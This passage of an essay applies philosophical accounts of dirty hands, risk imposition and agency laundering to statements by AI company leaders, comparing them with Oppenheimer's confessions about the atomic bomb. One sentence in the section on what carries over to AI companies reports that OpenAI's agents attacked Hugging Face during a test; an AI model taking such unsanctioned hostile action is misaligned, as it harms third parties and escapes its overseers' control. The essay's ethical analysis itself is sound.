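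In "Politics as a Vocation", the German sociologist Max Weber describes a leader who knowingly does bad in order to do good, and surrenders his soul. Walzer calls him a suffering servant. The leader lies and sends other men to their deaths with a heavy heart, and tells us that we can't know how much he suffers. Walzer agrees that we can't, because the leader "himself fixes the price he pays". People therefore suspect such leaders of masochism or hypocrisy, and Walzer thinks they are sometimes right.

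Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* is about terrorists in tsarist Russia who kill for their cause and are prepared to die for having killed. On the scaffold, in Walzer's phrase, they "wash their hands clean". Walzer considers this an extreme version of a sensible idea, which he compares to civil disobedience. People who break a law for moral reasons often accept the punishment to acknowledge that they broke it.

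Walzer prefers Camus's view because it makes us imagine a penalty that fits the crime, which requires looking closely at the crime. He thinks a leader's crimes should be limited by how much suffering the rest of us can bear, whereas Weber limits them only by how much the leader can bear. Walzer concedes that, although the state punishes people who break its laws, there is rarely anyone to punish a politician who has broken a moral rule for reasons of state. *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'* (de Wijze 2012) argues that punishment is still appropriate, although the usual justifications for it don't fit an act that was right all things considered.

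*Dirty hands and suffering* argues that a politician who accepts his dirty-handed acts calmly is not a bad politician for doing so. If that is right, a chief executive who looks untroubled on television may still know that he is doing wrong. It also strengthens the case for penalties, because they can be imposed on a leader whether or not he feels anguish.

### A wrong before any harm

Agamemnon and Patricia had each killed somebody, but the leaders' estimates concern deaths that may never happen and, on Amodei's figures, probably won't. It is hard to see what a leader could feel guilty about when the catastrophe hasn't occurred.

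Walzer rejects the idea, which he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a leader must wait for the outcome to learn whether his terrible act was justified. On this view, the leader's agony comes from not knowing how the act will turn out. A good result would justify it and end his guilt, while a bad one would make it a crime. Walzer answers that a good man would be relieved by a happy result but would still know that he had done wrong, and that "the anxiety of the gambler is of no great moral interest". Waiting has another flaw when the risk is extinction, because if the gamble failed, nobody would be alive to blame the leader or hear him apologise.

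Philosophers who work on the ethics of risk argue that exposing people to a risk without their consent can itself wrong them, even if no harm follows. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger is unhurt and never finds out. Most people would still say that the man wronged him. The chance of killing him was one in six, or about 17 percent, which is within the range Musk has given for AI going bad.

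The legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains this kind of wrong as a loss of autonomy, because imposing a risk on people takes safe options away from them. If someone hides traps in a field, his neighbours lose the option of walking across it safely, even if none of them ever steps on a trap. By the same reasoning, companies that build frontier AI take away everyone's option of living without the risk it brings.

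Driving is a problem for the claim that imposing a risk without consent is always wrong. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a small risk of death without asking them, and it is absurd to say that everyone who drives to work wrongs the pedestrians they pass. Wojtowicz holds that someone who maims you while driving perfectly safely may harm you but does not wrong you.

One answer is that imposing a risk on people wrongs them only if the risk is substantial. Suppose a careful drive to work has a one in ten million chance of killing somebody (an invented figure). A 25 percent chance of catastrophe is 2.5 million times as high, even before counting how many people would die. This answer fits most people's intuitions, but it doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as substantial, and many small risks can add up to a large one.

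The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looks instead at whether the people at risk belong to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic can meet this test, because drivers are also pedestrians and pedestrians eat food that lorries deliver. The risk from frontier AI is more one-sided. A handful of companies impose it on more than eight billion people, most of whom will never impose a comparable risk. The leaders can reply that everyone will share in the cures and wealth that AI produces, but they can't guarantee it.

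Public authorities also require drivers to have a licence and keep to speed limits, and drivers may have to answer to a court if they kill someone. These rules do not amount to the consent of each pedestrian, but they are the closest a large population can practically get to it. AI is subject to much less public regulation. In *I’m deeply uncomfortable*, Rogelberg (2026) reported in February that the United States had no federal regulations on AI safety, though many states had passed their own. When David Sacks mocked a proposed testing body as a "DMV for AI", he was comparing it to one of the institutions that make driving acceptable.

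These answers excuse the careful driver but not the AI companies. The race rationale might still excuse the companies, since it implies that a careful company lowers the risk to everyone. Suppose a second man is about to fire at the sleeping stranger with two bullets loaded, and the only way to stop him is to take the gun, remove one bullet and pull the trigger yourself. You have cut the stranger's risk from 33 percent to 17, but you have also pulled the trigger on him. If you wronged him, this is a case of dirty hands even if he is unhurt.

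A leader who is right that joining the AI race improves people's chances may still owe them something for not having asked them. A surgeon can impose a risk on an unconscious patient without wronging him if the operation improves his chances. But if she could easily have woken him and asked, she wrongs him by going ahead, even if the operation is in his interest. The public is more like the patient who could be asked. Governments could put the question to people through elections, legislation or treaties, and the companies have gone ahead without waiting for the answer.

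Uncertainty about who will cause a harm can make that debt easier to ignore. Walzer describes loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks so that no member knows whether he is an executioner. Walzer has no objection when the men think the execution is right and only want to be spared the feeling of having killed. But if a man believes the victim is innocent, takes part anyway for some overriding reason, and is comforted by the blanks, Walzer says his belief in the victim's innocence isn't morally serious. The heads of competing AI companies can take similar comfort, since each can tell himself that the catastrophe will probably start in someone else's laboratory.

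### Six tests for an avowal

Williams, Walzer and de Wijze did not write a checklist for chief executives, but their distinctions suggest what to look for. A leader who was avowing a wrong, and not just voicing a worry, would meet these six tests:

1. He speaks in the first person. A passer-by can regret that a child died, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. A leader who says that "the industry" is gambling is talking like a passer-by, even though he runs part of it.
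2. He names the people he is exposing. Fives reports Williams's view that guilt can direct a person towards those he has wronged, who may demand reparation. De Wijze likewise thinks that the victims of a dirty-handed act have a legitimate complaint, and it is hard to answer a complaint without saying whose it is.
3. He calls the act wrong as well as dangerous. Walzer contrasts his politician, who orders torture, with St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who finds killing in a just war terrible but doesn't think it wrong. A leader may be as sad as the soldier about the risks of AI without admitting any fault.
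4. It costs him something, and he doesn't fix the price himself. Weber's suffering servant fails here.
5. He changes what he does afterwards. A leader with dirty hands thinks he is right to go on, so he needn't stop. But he would take no more risk than his justification requires, and he would try to make amends. Walzer cites a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Nozick that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations.
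6. He accepts the judgement of other people who have the power to do something about it, as Camus's assassins did and as Patricia tried to do when she wrote to the state's attorney.

Any leader with a good speechwriter could pass tests 1 to 3. Accepting a real loss, changing course and submitting to someone else's judgement are harder to fake.

### Altman's lost sleep and Amodei's discomfort

Tucker Carlson interviewed Altman in September 2025. According to *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025), Carlson wanted Altman to admit that his power tormented him. After about half an hour of technical language and caveats, Altman said, "I haven't had a good night's sleep since ChatGPT launched," and laughed wryly. He attributed this to very small decisions about how a model behaves, which he said probably affect hundreds of millions of people, rather than to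 the risk of extinction.

Altman made his other remark, "The person you should hold accountable is me," when Carlson pressed him on the moral framework behind ChatGPT. Altman had described the written rules of behaviour that OpenAI gives its models. Philosophers and ethicists help shape these rules, but he and the board make the final decisions.

Two months later, on *60 Minutes*, Amodei told Anderson Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

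| Test | Altman on lost sleep | Altman on accountability | Amodei on his discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Names those exposed | Partly | No | No |
| Calls the act wrong | No | No | Nearly |
| Costs him something | Only by his own account | No | Very little |
| Changes later conduct | No clear sign | No clear sign | Partly |
| Accepts others' judgement | No | In words | Partly |

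Altman's lost sleep is almost a textbook case of Weber's suffering servant. He decides how much he should suffer, and because he does it alone at night, nobody else can check whether he has. He gets some credit for mentioning the hundreds of millions of people his decisions affect, but those are ChatGPT's users, and extinction would affect everybody. He was closer to agent-regret in June 2023, when he said he lost sleep over having launched ChatGPT, because that remark was at least about something he had done.

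In the same interview, Altman came closest to acknowledging a remainder when he talked about suicide. About 15,000 people kill themselves each week, he said, and if a tenth of them use ChatGPT, some 1,500 may have talked to it and then died anyway. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said, and added, "Maybe we could have said something better." He was speaking for OpenAI, about particular people he thought it might have failed. He also said the company might start alerting the authorities if a minor talked seriously about suicide and it couldn't reach the parents, though this was not its final position. These people had already died, and Altman may find it easier to feel responsible for them than for the billions who might die in the future.

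Altman passes the first test by telling people to hold him accountable, and he seems to pass the sixth. But accountability needs somebody who can demand an explanation and impose a consequence, and Altman didn't say who that should be or what they should be able to do to him. Carlson's viewers can't dismiss him. OpenAI's board might be able to, but it shares responsibility for the rules he was being asked about. He also didn't say he had done anything that called for a penalty. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) paraphrases him as telling the comedian Theo Von that July that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, somebody else would, and AI might slip away from the people most mindful of its consequences. He was justifying building AI, without admitting that building it wrongs anyone.

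Amodei's remark is the most interesting of the three because he is uncomfortable that a few people are making the decisions. If exposing people to a risk wrongs them partly because nobody asked them, then leaving the decisions to a few unelected people is part of the wrong. When he answered "no one", he conceded that he had no mandate. But he described the situation as an arrangement he dislikes, in which "a few people" decide, and only Cooper's question made clear that he was one of them. He did not say that he wrongs anyone by taking part.

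Amodei's later conduct is mixed. Rogelberg reports that in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safety and regulation. The gift was about 0.005 percent of the company's $380 billion valuation that month. Public First Action opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors, so the gift may have served Anthropic's interests as well as its principles. In the same month Amodei admitted that his company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", while claiming that it did more for safety than its rivals. He later called for a slowdown.

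Amodei comes closer than Altman to accepting judgement by others. He asked for regulation in the interview, and in September 2026 he proposed placing outside evaluators in every laboratory. But regulators and evaluators would mostly judge what the companies do next. Camus's assassins accepted a penalty for what they had already done, and Amodei has not suggested that anyone penalise him for the years he decided without a mandate.

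Neither man used a word like "sin", as the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did after his laboratory had built the atomic bomb. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, went further than Amodei. He resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation. He came close to admitting a failure of his own, but he didn't say whom he might have wronged, beyond writing that "the world is in peril".

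A sceptic can object that public speech doesn't reveal what anybody feels. Altman may lie awake thinking about extinction but prefer to talk about small decisions. Amodei may feel guilty but think it would be self-indulgent to say so on television. Interviewers also have their own purposes, and Carlson was trying to elicit angst. Altman also had a legal reason to be careful. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, had recently sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged him, and a chief executive in that position has to consider how an admission of guilt would sound in court.

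The objection is right about feelings, and it applies equally to leaders who do sound guilty, since a skilled speaker can display anguish on demand. It is weaker against the last three tests, because others can see whether a leader gives something up, changes course or lets somebody overrule him, whatever he feels. If he felt nothing but gave an independent body the power to halt his company's training runs, and obeyed when it used that power, he would be treating the people he puts at risk as having a claim on him.

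The failed tests count against treating these remarks as confessions, but they don't show that Altman or Amodei has a clear conscience. Either may have said more to a colleague or a spouse than to Carlson or Cooper.

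## Oppenheimer's statements of guilt after the war

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed and built the first atomic bombs. After the war he seemed to confess guilt, first to President Harry Truman and then to an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he spoke of sin. At other times he defended the work or said he had nothing on his conscience. Any comparison between him and the heads of AI companies depends on which of these statements is used.

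### The last months of the war

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, was also justified as a race. In a letter to the physicist I. I. Rabi, quoted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb* (2019), Oppenheimer wrote that he thought the Nazis left them no option but to go ahead. Allied scientists thought it very likely that some Germans were also working on a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project before Germany surrendered in May 1945 because he had learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb. At a government hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said that the laboratory worked faster after the surrender because they were "still more frantic to have the job done" before the war ended (transcript in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He was answering people who doubted his loyalty, so he had a reason to stress how hard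 he had worked, but the laboratory did test its first bomb within ten weeks of the surrender.

Oppenheimer also advised on how to use the bomb. A committee consulted Los Alamos about targets, and he testified that Hiroshima and Nagasaki were on "the list that seemed right to us". He was glad that the Secretary of War had crossed out Kyoto.

That summer, after a group of scientists petitioned against using the bomb, he and three other physicists, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, gave their views on whether to use it. They said that being scientists didn't especially qualify them to answer and that they disagreed among themselves. They still advised against the harmless alternative of setting one off over a desert "as a firecracker," which they said probably wouldn't impress anyone. "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan," Oppenheimer said in 1954. Officials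 had told them that an invasion was inevitable, and they had that in the back of their minds.

### "Blood on my hands"

On 25 October 1945, eleven weeks after Hiroshima, Oppenheimer went to see Truman with Robert Patterson, the new Secretary of War. He wanted international regulation of atomic energy to prevent an arms race with the Soviet Union. Truman asked him when the Soviets would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he didn't know, and Truman said, "Never." Oppenheimer then told Truman he felt he had blood on his hands.

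Nobody recorded Oppenheimer's conversation with Truman, but the historian Bill Black's *Blood on Our Hands* (Contingent Magazine, 2023) compares the surviving versions. In the earliest, a memo of May 1946, Truman complained to Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, about a "cry baby" scientist who had spent most of the visit wringing his hands and saying they had blood on them. That December Truman told the story again to the new Atomic Energy Commission, and its chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote it in his journal that night. In this version, he had told Oppenheimer that the blood was on Truman's hands and "to let me worry about that".

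The more colourful versions are later and less reliable. In 1969 Acheson told The New York Times that he had been in the room, but Truman's appointment calendar does not list him. He remembered Truman saying afterwards, "He didn't set that bomb off. I did." A version that went viral in 2023, in which Truman swears about a "cretin", comes from an English reference book whose editors seem to have translated a French translation of Acheson's words back into English. Black also doubts that Truman offered Oppenheimer a handkerchief. Biography's *Why Harry Truman Didn’t Like Oppenheimer* repeats a line from Ray Monk's life of Oppenheimer, in which Truman snaps that Oppenheimer "hasn't half as much blood on his hands as I have". The same line appears in a 1969 biography that has no footnotes, and Black thinks it sounds more like that book's Australian author than like Truman.

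Accounts differ on whose hands Oppenheimer said had blood on them. In both of Truman's accounts from 1946, he meant his own. Nuel Davis, who interviewed Oppenheimer for a 1968 book, quotes him as saying "I feel we have blood on our hands" and has Truman answer that it will all come out in the wash. The New York Review of Books also gives the remark as "we". In a third version, Oppenheimer says only that some atomic scientists feel this way.

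If Oppenheimer said "I", the remark was a confession. If he said "we", he might have been including Truman, and so accusing the president as well as himself. If he said "some scientists", he was reporting other people's feelings, though Black points out that he sometimes attributed his own thoughts to others. Truman's accounts are by far the earliest, but by then he was angry and had told the story more than once. Davis may have heard his version from Oppenheimer himself, about twenty years after the event. The evidence slightly favours "I".

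### The Los Alamos speech and international control

A week later, on 2 November, Oppenheimer spoke to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. He had just resigned as director, as the laboratory notes in its edition of the speech, *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He called himself a "fellow worrier about the fix we are in". An abridged text, *The fix we are in* (1945), takes its title from this phrase.

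Oppenheimer did not apologise in his farewell speech to the scientists. He told them that they had built the bomb because it was "an organic necessity", and that "if you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing". He thought it was good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes in its introduction to the excerpts, *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech* (1945), that he justified the pursuit of the bomb as inevitable.

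Oppenheimer criticized people who tried to "wiggle out" of the crisis. Some pointed to the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, which he expected to be as great as they said. Others said weapons had always been getting worse and the bomb was one more. He thought both groups made the danger greater by playing it down. Yet his own claim that building the bomb was an "organic necessity" is a more complete excuse for the builders than either argument, because nobody can blame people for something they could not have stopped.

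Oppenheimer proposed international control of atomic energy as "a pilot plant for a new type of international collaboration" that would eventually lead to a world without war. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), he recalled that the people who made the bomb had thought it might put an end to such wars altogether.

Oppenheimer worked for international control of atomic energy. Early in 1946 he joined a board of consultants under Lilienthal to help a committee chaired by Acheson draw up a plan, according to SuperSummary's guide to *American Prometheus*, the biography by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed putting the dangerous parts of the atomic industry under an international authority. Governments never agreed on one, and in 1954 Oppenheimer called the attempt "our abortive effort".

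In May 1946 Oppenheimer also wrote to Truman opposing a plan to test atomic bombs on warships. He argued that any ship struck by an atomic bomb would obviously sink, and that laboratory experiments would reveal more about radiation for much less money. He mentioned a "concern that has been expressed" that a military test might be inappropriate while plans to eliminate atomic weapons were just beginning, but said he wasn't competent to evaluate it. The letter provoked Truman's "cry baby" memo, and the navy carried out the test at Bikini Atoll in July.

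### "The physicists have known sin"

Oppenheimer's best-known confession comes from a 1947 lecture at MIT, printed as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948). He said that physicists felt a "peculiarly intimate responsibility" for suggesting, supporting and largely achieving atomic weapons, whose use had mercilessly shown the inhumanity of modern war. He went on to say that "the physicists have known sin", "in some sort of crude sense" that no vulgarity or humour could quite extinguish, and that they could not lose this knowledge. Time's *Expiation* reported this as a frank admission of science's sense of guilt.

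The rest of the lecture is much less penitent. Having admitted a wrong, Oppenheimer told his audience, in effect, that not much followed from it. A few paragraphs after the admission, he said he wouldn't argue against the idea that scientists should take responsibility for the fruits of their work, but that such responsibility could only be very modest. He said it had been ineffective and would remain so. It amounted to little more than telling learned men to be "properly uncomfortable", and at worst it gave scientists a pretext for meddling in matters they knew nothing about. Their true responsibility, he said, was to the "integrity and vigor" of their science.

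The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the sin might instead have been enjoying the work, according to *What Did Oppenheimer Say After the First Atomic Test?* (Warnock, 2023). Warnock asks who wouldn't have enjoyed working with brilliant people in a beautiful place on what they believed was a life-or-death project. Dyson's reading would explain how someone could feel they had sinned without thinking it was a mistake to build the bomb. But it doesn't fit the lecture well, since Oppenheimer mentioned the weapons "as they were in fact used" just before he mentioned sin, and did not mention enjoyment there.

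### The hydrogen bomb and "technically sweet"

From 1947 to 1952 Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, and at the end of October the committee met to consider a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The members unanimously advised against it. They thought an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment and hoped "by one means or another" to avoid the development of such weapons.

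They gave their reasons in two annexes. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the US president to say publicly that developing it was wrong on ethical principle. In the other annex, which Oppenheimer signed, Harvard president James Conant argued that holding back would set an example and put some limits on total war. Oppenheimer described Conant's annex as "not quite so ethical and fundamental".

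Oppenheimer objected to rushing the hydrogen bomb more than to researching it. Eight days before the meeting, he had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and that it had to be done. He feared the country would become committed to it "as the way to save the country and the peace". Like Amodei in 2026, he wanted the work to continue without a headlong race. The committee's report also called for more and better atomic weapons.

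Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb programme to go ahead. By Oppenheimer's account, the committee never again raised the moral questions or challenged the basic decision. He stayed on as chairman, though in 1950 he wondered aloud to colleagues whether someone else would do the job better.

In late 1953 the government moved to suspend Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in April 1954, he explained that he had dropped that opposition because a much better design existed by 1951. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, adding that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb, and he didn't think anybody had opposed making it.

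Three days later the chairman of the hearing board, Gordon Gray, suggested that Oppenheimer's moral concern must have grown as the weapon became more practical. Oppenheimer replied that the opposite was true when it came to building it. He said the 1949 design had been "a tortured thing", so one could argue against wanting the weapon even if it were possible to have it. Once he saw how to build it, he felt that "one had to at least make the thing".

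Gray also asked Oppenheimer when he had developed his strong moral convictions about the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer replied that it was when he realised that "we would tend to use any weapon we had". He thought there was a sharp distinction between developing a weapon and committing to use it, "but in fact we have not made it". This undermines his earlier remark about technical sweetness. If a country tends to use whatever it has, the time to argue is before the technical success, and his rule postpones the argument until it can do little good.

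Oppenheimer was fighting to keep his clearance when he testified, so his testimony isn't a neutral record of what he thought in 1949. His questioners suspected him of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, and it helped him to appear willing to go along with good engineering. But before the accusations, he had written to Conant that exploring the weapon "does have to be done".

### The Gita and a clear conscience

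Three years after the first test, Oppenheimer told *Time* that the explosion had reminded him of a line from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture: "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds." He repeated the story later, most famously on film. His brother Frank, who was with him at the test, remembered him saying only "It worked." Both accounts may be true, since Oppenheimer claimed only to have thought of the line.

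Whenever Oppenheimer told the full story behind his line about becoming Death, he explained its context. The god Vishnu, trying to persuade a prince to do his duty, takes on his many-armed form to impress him and calls himself Death. Many people hear the line as Oppenheimer's horror at himself, but his place in the scene is more naturally that of the prince, who is hearing an argument for going ahead. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes the bomb-makers' quoting of poetry as a way of expressing "awful pride".

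In 1961 Oppenheimer was blunter, saying "I carry no weight on my conscience," according to Warnock. He said scientists had changed the conditions in which people lived, but what anyone did with those changes was a problem for governments. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark about sin, which he never withdrew. De Wijze's tragic-remorse, the feeling of being dirtied by an act one would do again, allows for guilt without regret over the choice, but it still requires some of the weight on the conscience that Oppenheimer said he didn't carry.

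### The six tests applied

The table below applies the six tests of an avowal from the previous section to Oppenheimer. The conduct column covers what he did in the years after each statement.

| Statement | First person | Names those exposed | Calls the act wrong | Costs him something | Changes conduct | Accepts others' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood on hands, October 1945 | Probably | No | Nearly | Truman's goodwill | Partly | No |
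| Los Alamos speech, November 1945 | "We" | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| "Known sin", 1947 | As one of "the physicists" | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Gita line, 1948 and later | "We all" | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| "Technically sweet", 1954 | "You" | No | No | No | No | On other charges |
| Clear conscience, 1961 | Yes | No | No, he denies it | No | No | No |

Oppenheimer's conduct was the strongest part of his record. Through the plan for international control, the letter about the naval test and the 1949 advice, he tried to reduce a danger he had helped to create, and he continued after Truman had made his irritation plain. But he had gone to Truman to ask for international control, so these efforts did not begin with his remark about blood. He also continued to help the government improve its atomic arsenal.

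Oppenheimer didn't mention the people of Hiroshima or Nagasaki in any of these statements. He spoke of having blood on his hands but didn't say whose. He came closest in the Los Alamos speech, when he said that the work affected "many living people, and potentially all people".

Oppenheimer did submit to other people's judgement once. In December 1953 Lewis Strauss, by then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave him a day to end his consultancy quietly and avoid security charges. He refused, because resigning would mean accepting that he wasn't fit to serve the government, and he lost his clearance. This was a real penalty imposed by others, but it had nothing to do with the people killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The most closely related charge was that he had slowed work on the hydrogen bomb.

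### Von Neumann's jibe

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, supposedly answered Oppenheimer's talk of sin by joking that "some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Quotewise's page of that title gives no source and doesn't mention Oppenheimer.

Black thinks Truman resented Oppenheimer's remark about having blood on his hands because, by assuming the guilt for the bomb, Oppenheimer was also taking credit for it. Truman wanted the credit himself, along with whatever guilt came with it. A letter in Physics Today's *Of Martians, Aerodynamics and Fathering the Bomb* says that Oppenheimer often claimed not to want to be known as the father of the atomic bomb, but was frequently proud of his part in it.

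But guilt and credit both depend on having made a large contribution. An important person who honestly confesses to a great wrong will always sound a little boastful, because he has to say that he did it. The joke therefore fits true confessions as well as false ones. Telling them apart would require checking whether the speaker exaggerated his part or gained by speaking.

Oppenheimer's statements of guilt were not obviously attempts to gain fame or credit. He was already famous for running Los Alamos. In the MIT lecture he attributed the sin to physicists in general, and he volunteered that radar had done more than the atomic bomb to decide the war, which he would have been unlikely to mention if he wanted credit for ending it. He spoke to Truman in private and annoyed him, though Truman was the person whose help he most needed. He may still have enjoyed sounding tragic, since a person can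 be vain and also feel guilty.

The joke is more damaging to the head of an AI company. Everyone knew in 1947 that the bomb worked, so Oppenheimer added nothing to its reputation by expressing guilt. A chief executive's warning can advertise the company's future models, because nobody has seen them yet.

### What carries over to AI companies

Oppenheimer spoke mostly after the bombings, when he could mourn the people killed in Hiroshima but not save them. AI leaders such as Amodei and Altman are speaking before any catastrophe and can still change the odds they describe. An admission from them is therefore more valuable than his if they act on it, but harder to excuse if they don't.

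Oppenheimer worked for a government at war. He could advise on targets, but Truman gave the order and insisted on saying so. That is why Oppenheimer could say in 1961 that the use of the bomb was a matter for governments. No president has claimed the decision to build frontier AI as his own. AI company leaders decide what to build and when to release it, which gives them part of Truman's role as well as Oppenheimer's. They also founded or joined their companies in peacetime and compete for customers as well as against hostile states.

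Oppenheimer's distinction between developing a weapon and using it is even weaker for AI. An atomic bomb stays in storage until someone decides to use it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided to use them for anything.

Los Alamos in the summer of 1945 is a warning about building a dangerous technology because rivals might build it first. The scientists started because they feared a German bomb, but when that danger disappeared, they sped up and found other reasons to finish. An AI leader who says he builds only because his rivals do might therefore say in advance what he would do if they stopped.

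The 1949 committee argued almost the reverse of the race rationale, which assumes that rivals will build dangerous AI whatever a company does. Its members thought the Soviet effort was largely imitative, so an American hydrogen bomb would give the Soviets more reason to build one. Oppenheimer testified that if the United States had done nothing about the atom during the war, the Soviets might still have got a bomb eventually, but not nearly so soon. By 1954, however, he thought it had probably been "wholly beyond our power" to prevent the Soviets from getting the hydrogen bomb. Truman didn't take the committee's advice, so nobody knows whether restraint would have worked. The committee's reasoning raises the question of how much of the work by an AI company's rivals is a response to that company.

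Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the whole atmosphere, causing human extinction. A report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded that such a reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it and so would not spread. According to a later story, Compton had set a maximum acceptable chance of destroying the world, far lower than any odds Musk or Amodei has quoted. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected the idea that there had been any such probability, because he considered ignition impossible. Whether or not the story about Compton is true, the physicists treated the end of the world as something to rule out before the test, and they could do so because the physics was well understood. AI companies have no equation for calculating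 whether they will be able to control their next models, and they have carried on at odds that none of the physicists is known to have considered.

People who build AI have quoted Oppenheimer, usually to explain why they go ahead. When asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, Geoffrey Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about technical sweetness. Altman has paraphrased Oppenheimer to The New York Times as believing that technology happens because it is possible. This is close to the "organic necessity" Oppenheimer spoke of in November 1945, and to Altman's own email to Musk saying that almost nothing could stop humanity from building AI. Altman's paraphrase leaves out that in 1949 Oppenheimer advised his government not to rush into building a hydrogen bomb, even though he knew one was probably possible.

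The paraphrases also leave out the second half of Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark, in which he said that people argue about what to do with an invention only after it has succeeded. Americans, including Oppenheimer, argued at length about the atomic bomb after 1945. Nobody would be left to argue about a frontier model if it caused the human extinction that Amodei and Musk say is possible.

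## How admitting a risk can shift responsibility for it

In his farewell speech at Los Alamos, Oppenheimer admitted that the bomb had put everyone in a fix, but he also called building it an "organic necessity." Anyone who accepted both statements would have concluded that something terrible had happened and that no one in particular was responsible. Critics who accuse AI leaders of responsibility laundering suspect that the leaders' warnings have the same effect.

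### Agency laundering

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) gives the most careful account of how this works. The paper is about companies and public bodies that let software make decisions for them, but its simplest example involves no software. The chair of a university department wants to abolish phlogiston studies (phlogiston was the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things). She has the power to do it herself, but the department's phlogiston experts would be furious. So she hands the decision to a committee of people she knows want the subject gone, and when the experts complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

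According to Rubel and colleagues, a person launders her agency when five things are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some area, such as a curriculum.
2. She ensures that another person, body or process has some causal part in what happens there.
3. She presents it, openly or by implication, as having qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing this, she obscures how much of the outcome she caused.
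5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for events she is responsible for.

The fifth condition matters most, because these philosophers think being responsible for something means other people may ask you for your reasons. They imagine another chair who also knows any committee will vote against phlogiston, but who appoints one because she believes departments should govern themselves. Her role may be just as hard to see, but her committee isn't a sham, and she can truthfully explain why she set it up.

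People can launder responsibility even for good decisions. Abolishing phlogiston studies may be the right thing to do, but the first chair still denied her colleagues the explanation she owed them. In the same way, the head of an AI company could be right that the world is safer with his company in the race and still be laundering his responsibility for joining it.

Admitting a risk doesn't by itself meet the five conditions for laundering responsibility. A leader who said "My company may kill you, and I have decided to carry on" would invite people to demand his reasons. If a leader does launder responsibility, he does it by adding claims about who is causing the danger or who ought to stop it. The admission may make those claims easier to accept, because people who have just heard something so frank are less likely to ask what the speaker left out.

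### Forecasting one's own acts

Uber used to tell its drivers when it expected high "surge" fares. Drivers went where the app sent them, and sometimes so many came that there was no longer a shortage of drivers and fares were normal. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues consider this laundering, because Uber had designed the payment system and was using the forecasts to move drivers. They don't object in the same way when the app reminds a driver that she is close to her earnings goal, because it is obvious that Uber is prompting her.

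AI leaders also forecast things they are helping to bring about. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He didn't mention who would hand it over, although his own company, Anthropic, is one of the few that could. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, driven mainly by "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". At Anthropic, people decide how much of that work to give to Claude. Uber made high fares less likely by predicting them, but a leader who predicts a race to powerful AI can make one more likely by giving investors and rivals a reason to take part.

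Several philosophers have argued that people can't treat their own free acts simply as things to be forecast. In 1958, Stuart Hampshire and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a person who is still making up his mind can't already be certain, on the basis of evidence, what he will do, because then he would have nothing left to decide. If somebody asks whether a friend of yours will come to a party, you can answer from her habits. If somebody asks whether you will come, you normally think about whether to go, and your answer settles it. Because the choice is yours, "I usually stay at home, so about 30 percent" would be a strange reply.

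Richard Moran developed this idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sworn to quit. Back at the gaming table, the gambler looks at his resolution as a fact about himself and wonders whether it is strong enough to stop him. But it can stop him only if he continues to stand by it. By treating it as evidence of what he will do, he has stopped resolving to quit and is only observing his own weakness.

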